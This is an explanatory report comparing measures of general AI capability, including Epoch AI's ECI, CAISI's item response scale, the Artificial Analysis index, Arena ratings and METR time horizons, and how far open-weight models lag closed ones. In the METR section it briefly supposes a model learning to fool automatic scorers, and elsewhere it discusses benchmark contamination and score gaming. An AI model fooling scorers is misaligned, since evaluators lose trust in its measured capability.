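### CAISI's version

CAISI applies the same idea to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. In CAISI (2026), its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

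p = σ(θ − δ)

This is a one-parameter model because tasks in it differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose it for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Omitting the slope parameter matters less here than it would in a fit to whole benchmarks, because the spread of task difficulties within each benchmark already makes some benchmarks' scores rise more steeply with capability than others'.

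With task-level data, evaluators can also estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on some of the tasks, once they know how difficult each task is. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one cyber benchmark this way.

CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. One log-odds unit is therefore 400 / ln(10), or about 174 points. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro puts GPT-5.5 at 1260 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. The 511-point difference multiplies the odds by about 19, so GPT-5.5 should solve 95% of tasks on which GPT-5.4 mini has an even chance.

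CAISI and the ECI also weight benchmarks differently. For the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI fitted the model with equal weight on each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and on each benchmark within a domain. Without this weighting, a benchmark with 489 tasks would count about 16 times as much as one with 30. The ECI has no rule for balancing subjects, so a subject with more benchmarks and more scores has more influence.

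CAISI's fits are smaller than the ECI's but more uniform. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation used 16 benchmarks and the GLM-5.2 assessment used 15, each with 35 models. CAISI controlled the agent software and the token budgets, while many of the ECI's scores come from developers and leaderboards. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI kept older tests such as MMLU-Pro in the fit alongside newer ones, which helps link old models with new ones. It also fitted a separate cyber scale.

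### What the two indices do with a specialised model

Both indices give a model a single number, even if it is strong in one subject and weak in another. For such a model, the number falls somewhere in between, depending on the weights given to its scores. Both indices place a model roughly where its weighted total of expected scores equals its weighted total of actual scores. CAISI sets the weights by rule. In the Bayesian ECI, a benchmark's weight is approximately its slope divided by the square of its noise level, so benchmarks with steep slopes and low noise count most.

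Suppose two models have been tested only on WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and both tests are equally noisy. The first performs like a model at ECI 150 on ARC-AGI and like one at 140 on WeirdML. The second does the reverse. The ECI equation gives the first model about 148.5 and the second about 141.5, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model that is good at what steep benchmarks test therefore scores higher, whether or not those skills are more general.

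With CAISI's weights, improving in one domain raises a model's weighted average only in proportion to that domain's weight. If training raises the share of software tasks a model solves by 20 percentage points and changes nothing else, its weighted average rises by 4 points. Two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number in each benchmark get the same rating, even if one solves the hardest tasks and fails some easy ones.

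The ECI is also more sensitive to which benchmarks a specialized model has been tested on. A coding model with results in many subjects will get a low ECI despite its skill at coding, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A similar model with results only on coding benchmarks may get a high one, because its general capability is then estimated from coding scores alone. This matters less for CAISI, which runs a common set of benchmarks itself.

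CAISI's overall scale has a further drawback for a test of cyberattack skills, because one fifth of its weight in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation comes from cyber tasks. A model that is unusually good at cyberattacks therefore places higher on the axis, which raises its expected score and shrinks its residual. The general ECI has less of this problem because many of the cyber benchmarks Epoch AI tracks count only towards a separate Cyber ECI.

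### How far separate fits agree

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected 923,158 records of AI agents attempting tasks from 30 benchmarks. They fitted CAISI's one-parameter equation to individual tasks, using only each model's best set-up on each benchmark. For the 74 models that also had an ECI, the rank correlation between the resulting order and the ECI order was 0.84, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.85 when they used only programming tasks and Epoch AI's software index, and 0.84 for mathematics.

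A rank correlation of 0.84 is decent agreement, given that one fit uses single agent tasks and the other uses whole benchmarks of many kinds. But if capabilities are roughly normally distributed, it still means that the two lists put about one in six pairs of models in opposite order. The fits also aren't fully independent, because they share some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. And any two sensible lists will agree to some extent if they include both very weak and very strong models.

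The slope seems to matter less than the choice of data. When Krsteski and colleagues added a slope for each task, the new ordering had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the old one.

But agreement on the order isn't enough for predicting dangerous-capability scores. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found the same in a different application, measuring how fast the price of AI services falls when capability is held constant. He fitted an item response model to 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten older benchmarks with results from both before and after July 2024 linked the generations. He estimated their difficulties and slopes first, then held them fixed while fitting the others. This keeps new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any fault in the ten affects all the other estimates.

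Six of the ten did show signs of a fault. Models from different release years scored differently on them than their capability would suggest, which is consistent with test questions leaking into training data. When Zhu dropped these six, the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998). But the distances between models did change, so the estimated yearly fall in log prices shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. In his preferred calculation, which allows for errors in the capability estimates, it shrank from 0.51 to 0.34.

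A curve for dangerous-capability scores depends on those distances in the same way. If the scale places a new model 12 points above the calibration set instead of 6, the expected score changes even though the model ranks first in both cases. Two indices can therefore have a high rank correlation and still produce different residuals.

Zhu's work also suggests why the priors in the Bayesian ECI are useful. He found that a beta distribution like Epoch AI's had no best fit on his data, and that estimates of a separate noise level for each benchmark collapsed where a benchmark had few scores. If a benchmark has only two scores, some choice of difficulty and slope fits both perfectly, so its noise appears to be zero. Zhu switched to logits and a single noise level for all benchmarks. Epoch AI's priors keep each noise level away from zero, which is probably why its version can estimate them separately.

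### Where the estimates are weakest

The errors in these fits vary widely. Zhu's scale has GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fixed at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The standard errors of capability range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. A model with an estimated capability of 0 has an expected GPQA Diamond score of 50%. With the median error, the 95% range for that expected score is 43% to 57%. With the largest error, it is less than 1% to more than 99%, so the estimate hardly narrows down the model's position. Krsteski and colleagues also warn against reading their estimates for thinly tested models as global rankings.

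The ECI has the same unevenness, even though models with fewer than four results don't get in. These are the Epoch AI values for 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 | 17 |
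| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39 |

The two anchor models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval partly because it is close to GPT-5, one of the anchors. Claude Opus 5 is further from both anchors.

The newest models are hard to place even when they have scores on many benchmarks, because many of those benchmarks are saturated. GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On ARC-AGI, the difference between 98.4% and 99.4% corresponds to 5 ECI points, and a few flawed questions could account for it.

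Newer benchmarks leave more room for models to improve, but their difficulty is uncertain. Suppose a model at ECI 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark. If the slope is 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, the difficulty is about 169. If it is 0.08, like WeirdML's, the difficulty is about 199. Scores close to zero are weak evidence of which is right. Based on this benchmark alone, the first model to score 50% could be at 169 or 199, and only its other scores would narrow that down. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A model that suddenly does well on one of them may therefore start too high on the axis and move down as other models catch up.

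At the top of the September 2026 index, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of one another, and each has an interval about 6 points wide, so their order is very uncertain. The intervals may even be too narrow, because they are based on resampling the data, which would not reveal that a developer had trained a model on the test questions.

Qwen3-Max's interval extends 14 points above its ECI but only 3 below. On a dangerous-capability test with the same difficulty and slope as ARC-AGI, its expected score would be 26% at the lower end of the interval and 93% at the upper end. Almost any score on such a test would therefore be compatible with Qwen3-Max's position on the axis.

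## Fixed-weight composites, preference ratings and time horizons

Epoch AI and CAISI estimate the difficulty of tests from the scores themselves. Three other widely used measures do not. A composite index averages a chosen set of tests, Arena ratings use people's votes instead of test scores, and METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

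A composite index is an average of benchmark scores with weights set by its maker. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests open-weight and closed models under the same conditions, publishes a widely used one. Artificial Analysis lists these components for version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026:

| Category | Test | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
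| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
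| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy (10%) and not making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The index is a weighted sum of the scores. The AA-Briefcase result is a rating based on comparisons between models, so Artificial Analysis first converts it to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,475 counts as 49%.

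The choice of weights can considerably change the gap between two models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, which uses the tests of version 4.3, gives GPT-5.6 Sol an index of 47 and Claude Sonnet 5 an index of 32. On Terminal-Bench, Sol scored 40% and Sonnet scored 5%. With a weight of 10%, that test accounts for 3.5 of the 15 points between them. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had the same weight but accounts for only 0.3 points, because the scores were 57% and 54%. If Artificial Analysis had given Terminal-Bench's weight to SciCode instead, the gap would have been about 12 points.

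Unlike an item response index, a composite also gives a percentage point the same value anywhere on a test's scale. A rise from 5% to 15% on a test with a 10% weight adds one index point, and so does a rise from 45% to 55%. In log-odds, the first rise is three times as large as the second, so equal steps on the index are not equal steps in capability.

The index is least reliable at the bottom, where models score close to zero on most of the tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) tracked 324 open-weight models on version 4.1. That version ranked Solar Mini above Mixtral 8×7B and Llama-2-70B, which yaroslavvb considers stronger models. Calibration sets often include weak models like these, and their order on the index may be mostly noise.

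### What a new version does to the scores

Artificial Analysis often changes the tests, mainly to replace saturated ones. Version 5.0.1 came only five months after version 4.1 (June 2026), but it keeps none of the ten components of version 4.1 in the same form.

Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA, which together make up 30% of the weight. It dropped two tests, cut the weight of GDPval-AA (a test of office work) from 20% to 10%, and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench. The version 4.1 scores below come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the version 4.3 scores come from its announcement of that version.

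| Model | Weights | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | 38 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | 42 | 26 | −16 |

The order stayed the same, but every score fell, and the weaker models lost more. The line 1.28 × old score − 27.7 gives all five new scores to within a point. For these models, the new version mostly lowered and stretched the scale. That would barely change the residuals from a calibration curve, as long as every model's score came from the same version.

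Mixing scores from different versions would make model comparisons misleading. Claude Opus 5 scores 51 on version 4.3, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna scored on version 4.1. Someone who added Opus 5 to an older calibration set would therefore rank the two models as equal, although Luna is 13 points behind on version 4.3. The expected score for Opus 5 on a dangerous-capability test would then be too low, so an ordinary result would look alarming.

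A new version can also change the gap between two models. On version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Days later, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a 6-point lead on version 4.3. The two versions differ in only two tests, with a combined weight of 15%. Even a change of graders can matter slightly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one test and the AI models that grade three others, most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

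New versions also create missing scores, because Artificial Analysis has to run the new tests on every older model. Of the 87 models in Raschka's (2026) architecture gallery that have an Artificial Analysis page, only 15 had a total for version 5.0 on 2 November 2026. Some published totals are estimates while tests are still pending. A composite requires a score for every component, whereas an item response index could place the other models using their old results.

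### Raising the index without raising capability

A developer can raise a model's composite score by training on the composite's public tests or on close imitations of them. To limit this, Artificial Analysis increased the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% of its composite in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. Private tests prevent direct copying, but a developer can still train for the same type of task.

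The 5% for not making up answers raises a different problem, because it rewards a habit. It depends on the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that difference accounts for about 2 points of Astra's 6-point lead on version 4.3. Astra's factual accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the model did not simply answer fewer questions. But a developer could gain similar points by training a model to decline whenever it is unsure, which would not make it better at coding or attacking computers.

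### Arena ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes to ratings on the same kind of scale as CAISI's. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them. CAISI's equation has the same form, with a task in place of the opposing model.

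Two common ways to fit the ratings are the Elo system and the Bradley-Terry model. Elo updates both AI models' ratings after each vote, so the order of the votes affects the result. Bradley-Terry finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely. Neither method needs votes on every pair of AI models, because two that were never compared directly can be linked through common opponents.

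Votes measure which answers people prefer on the questions they bring, so ratings based on them can differ a lot from capability on hard tasks. Suppose model A answers 90% of hard questions correctly and model B answers 50%, with independent mistakes. Voters always choose a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise choose at random. On hard questions, A wins 70% of the votes, a lead of 147 rating points. If only one question in ten is hard and both models get the rest right, A wins 52% overall and leads by 14 points. If voters also like B's layout and choose B 55% of the time on the easy questions, B leads by 17 points.

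A developer could therefore raise a model's rating by making its answers longer, friendlier or better laid out. It could also enter several versions of the model and publish only the best result. If ten equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. Votes still carry information about capability. In the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, ratings of this kind predicted benchmark scores almost as well as the first principal component did.

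The ratings are also relative. As on the ECI, only the differences between models are meaningful. If the formula held exactly, adding new models would not change the rating differences between old ones. In practice, a model may do well against some opponents and badly against others, for instance because its style contrasts with theirs, and its rating then depends on which opponents it is compared with.

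Artificial Analysis faces the same problem on the tests where AI judges compare models' work in pairs. On GDPval-AA, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1748 in July 2026 but 1624 in the later comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, after Artificial Analysis had changed how it sampled the pairs and re-anchored the scale. For AA-Briefcase, it freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index. This keeps the index stable, but two models may then have ratings based on different opponents.

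### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's public data, which cover 26 models and 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering.

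METR had software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted

logit(probability of success) = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time. The probability is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 3 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 6.5 minutes.

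METR's time-horizon method is close to an item response model, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans, whereas Epoch AI and CAISI estimate difficulty from models' scores. Its unit, time, therefore has a meaning outside AI. A missing result on one task does little harm, because the task's length is already known. But a model that METR has not tested has no time horizon, however many benchmark scores it has.

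The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relation from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did. An axis of log time horizon spreads models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes too far apart.

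### Converting the ECI to time horizons

Ho and colleagues checked how closely their capability numbers track METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. They also tried to predict horizons from single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared at least five models with METR's data, and the median R² among those 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than the average horizon would.

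Six single benchmarks did better than the combined number, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each covered at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined number. The 0.85 also rests on roughly ten test models, so it is encouraging but imprecise.

With C as capability on the paper's scale, the fitted relation is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, which gives a time horizon of 3.8 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian put it at 4 minutes. On the ECI scale, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points.

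### The ceiling on long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon accurately, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The strongest models now complete most of its long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The series that Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed ends that month with Claude Mythos.

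Ho and colleagues' formula is not a good substitute when applied to the strongest models. For Claude Opus 5, which has an ECI of 161.6, it gives a time horizon of about 18 hours, with a range of 12 to 29 hours across the ECI's 90% interval. The formula is also based on models no stronger than GPT-5, for which it gives 3 hours. Time horizons can therefore help with older models in a calibration set, but cannot yet place the newest closed models, whose dangerous-capability scores are often the ones in question.

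METR designs the tasks, but developers could still lengthen a model's horizon by training it heavily on similar software tasks, without making it better at anything else. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure, so a model that learned to fool such scorers would also get a longer horizon unless METR noticed.

### The five measures compared

| Measure | Models covered | Effect of a missing result | Are equal steps comparable? | Who controls the content | How the number can rise without general capability |
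|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | Those with nearly complete scores | Researchers must fill it in | No, the scale flattens near its maximum | Researchers who choose the benchmarks | Training on those benchmarks |
| Item response index | Those with enough scores on linked tests | The fit uses the other scores | Yes in log-odds, if the equation holds | Epoch AI or CAISI | Training on the tests with most influence |
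| Artificial Analysis index | Those tested on the current version | No total, or an estimate | No, a point is a weighted percentage point | Artificial Analysis | Training on public tests, or declining more questions |
| Arena rating | Those on the site | Other opponents provide the link | Only as odds of winning a vote | Users | Pleasing style, or publishing the best of many versions |
| Time horizon | 26 in METR's public data | Small for one task, but an untested model has no horizon | Not between 2 and 30 minutes, and unreliable above 16 hours | METR | Training on similar software tasks, or fooling the scorer |

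## Putting open and closed models on an equal footing

Every measure of general capability relies on test results, and open and closed models are often tested differently. A closed model's developer tests it on the developer's own servers, with tools built for that model. Outsiders may test an open-weight model through a hosting company, with generic agent software, which lets a model use tools and work in steps. Part of any difference between the two scores may therefore come from how the models were tested.

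### What testers have to hold constant

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of careful matching. CAISI has since become CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its 2026 evaluations of open-weight models carry the old name.

| Condition | How it can distort a comparison | What CAISI did |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Developers can report their best set-up | Ran the models itself, GLM-5.2 on its own servers |
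| Agent software | Better tools raise scores | Used the same simple agent for all models |
| Token budget | Longer attempts solve more tasks | Set the same limit for all models on each test |
| Reasoning setting | More reasoning usually raises scores | Ran GLM-5.2 at maximum, with Z.ai's recommended settings |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights can lower scores | Used the 8-bit version, which Z.ai itself seems to serve |
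| Safety filters | A blocked attempt counts as a failure | Tested the closed models with their filters off |

CAISI avoided a common problem by running the weights on its own servers. According to *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, testers with private questions often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from reaching the developer. Bugs at these companies sometimes lower the scores slightly, which is hard to detect.

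Self-hosting can also introduce errors. To check for them, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published results, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 (competition maths), and reproduced those results. This check would catch a serious installation mistake, but it could miss a small drop in performance because CAISI's 91.4% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2 points. It could also miss a fault that only affects long sessions with tools, since both tests consist of self-contained questions.

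For most agent tests CAISI limited each model to a number of weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input includes everything the agent sends to the model again at each step. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 500,000 distinct tokens and sends 20 million in total. Its weighted count is 100,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 615,000. That exceeds CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified but not its limit of 1 million for PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages.

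Two models with the same token budget can cost different amounts to run. On tasks that both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini solved, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark. Equal spending limits would have given the two models different token budgets.

The reasoning setting can affect a model's score more than whether the model is open or closed. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. In early ECI data, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138.0 without reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens. Comparing an open model at full effort with a closed one at its default would mostly measure the effect of the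 setting.

CAISI ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that block certain requests. The public versions have these safeguards switched on, so most outsiders can't repeat the tests under the same conditions. CAISI left in place the refusals each model had learned in training. The comparison is still not quite equal, because anyone with GLM-5.2's weights can remove its refusals, and CAISI did not test a version without them. Refusals rarely affect a maths test but can greatly lower a cyberattack score.

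### Whether a common agent is fair

Using the same agent for every model is consistent, but the agent may suit some models better than others. A developer may have trained its model to work with a particular prompt or set of tools. A generic agent would then under-elicit the model, and its score would understate what it can do.

CAISI's own results confirm that this happens. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the maths tests without a prompt recommended by Z.ai, so CAISI used the prompt. CAISI made no similar adjustment for most of the agent tests. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token budget. This affects closed models too, and CAISI does not estimate whether open models lose more.

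The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation allows a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Near DeepSeek's level, one percentage point in the weighted average score corresponds to about 26 rating points, and the best closed models gained about 54 rating points a month. Mathematics has a fifth of the weight, so a loss of 5–10 percentage points on the maths tests would lower the weighted average by 1–2 points and the rating by about 26–52 points. That would put the model about half a month to a month further behind.

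Under-elicitation on agent tests could have a larger effect. To match Claude Opus 4.6's rating, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need to score about 19 percentage points higher on the software and cyber tests, if its other scores stayed the same. Better tools have produced larger gains, such as raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62%. But they would probably raise Opus 4.6's scores too, so under-elicitation could explain the whole gap only if it affected DeepSeek much more than Opus.

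### How many months open models are behind

Evaluators often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months.

CAISI, Epoch AI, AISI and yaroslavvb measured how far open models lag closed ones on their own scales or on the Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which covers models since November 2022 on one continuous scale and whose design draws on the ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used the Cyber ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result from a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture.

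| Open-weight model | Measured on | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index 4.1 | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's scale | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index 4.1 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's general scale | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 | AISI |
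| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 5.7 | Raschka |
| Best open models, January to May | ECI | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open models | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Best open models | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Best open models | IKEA assembly test | about 7 | Epoch AI |

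The two estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in CAISI's evaluation differ enough to change what one would expect from the model. A lag of eight months puts it level with GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, while a lag of two months puts it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Epoch AI put at 155 and 156. On a dangerous-capability test with ARC-AGI's slope and an expected score of 50% at ECI 150, the model's expected score would be about 77% if the two-month estimate is right.

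The estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. yaroslavvb found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag on its 17 benchmarks was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out, and has grown since. AISI measured a longer lag for earlier open-weight models (6 to 10 months) than for GLM-5.2, which suggests that the lag in cyber skills is shrinking.

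### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. These are CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the cyber test:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97% | 92% |
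| PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Public | 96% | 94% |
| PortBench | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Private | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek averages 88% on the six public tests, close to Opus's 87%, but only 45% on the two private ones, where Opus averages about 62%. DeepSeek's technical report included neither private test, whereas CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results.

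The table alone is not enough to establish that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. Four of the six public tests are close to saturated, so a difference between the models would barely show on them anyway. DeepSeek was also 14 points behind on the cyber test, which is public and hard. The difficulty of the private tests therefore probably accounts for some of the gap on them.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI still agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

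The broadest evidence on private tests comes from the comparison of 17 benchmarks, where open models lag behind closed ones by nearly twice as much on private benchmarks as on public ones. The analysis attributes the difference to open-model developers who fail to filter test questions out of their training data, train for the tests, or both. Even training on similar tasks, without the test questions themselves, can raise scores on that kind of task more than it raises ability elsewhere.

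Some biases in the data may instead exaggerate the lag on private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Testers send the ARC-AGI questions to closed models through the developers' own services, but to open models through other hosts. Both could help closed models, as could the bugs at hosting companies. Another problem is that Claude Opus 4.7 decided which of the roughly 110 data points to accept, although the human researchers overruled some of its decisions. The gap between private and public tests is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

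Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index moved further towards private tests, basing 60% of the score on private questions or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not yet have public weights. Models with published weights scored at most 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The new version also gave more weight to long agent tasks, so we can't attribute the whole change to private testing.

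Models rank quite differently on individual tests in version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Opus 5.5. The test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between their overall scores. But Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another possible cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese developers have relied on it, though several of the leading ones deny this. A distilled model would probably do best on the kinds of tasks its developer had given the stronger model and less well on unfamiliar ones, which is the same pattern that training for tests would produce. Tom's Hardware also mentions a forecast that better defences against distillation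 could lengthen the lag to about nine months, from three to six.

It remains uncertain how far behind open models are in practical use. One speculation, in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, is that the lag is longer on real work than on benchmarks, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from businesses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for, which they say was not true of DeepSeek R1.

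### How small score differences turn into months

The usual formula for the lag is

lag = D − T(S)

where D is the open model's release date, S is its score, and T(S) is the first date on which any closed model scored at least S. The result depends heavily on how fast closed models were improving around that score, as these values from Epoch AI's May 2026 data show:

| Model | Weights | Released | ECI |
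|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

If we count only these closed models, GLM-5.1 matches GPT-5 and lags by 8.0 months. Kimi K2.6 scores above GPT-5, so it matches Gemini 3 Pro and lags by 5.0 months. If GLM-5.1 had scored just 0.07 points higher, it would also have matched Gemini 3 Pro, with a lag of 4.6 months.

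The best closed score was flat between August and November 2025 and then jumped. A tiny difference in score can change the lag by months where the best score is flat, but all scores from 150.01 to 153.45 give the same matching date because the best score jumped over that range. If the best score rises steadily by r points a month, an error of e points changes the lag by e / r months. The ECI rose by about one point a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so an error of two points would normally change the lag by about two months. GLM-5.1's 90% interval runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so the lag of a single model is very uncertain.

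Both lags in this example are longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI reports for open models. Epoch AI probably uses a different matching rule.

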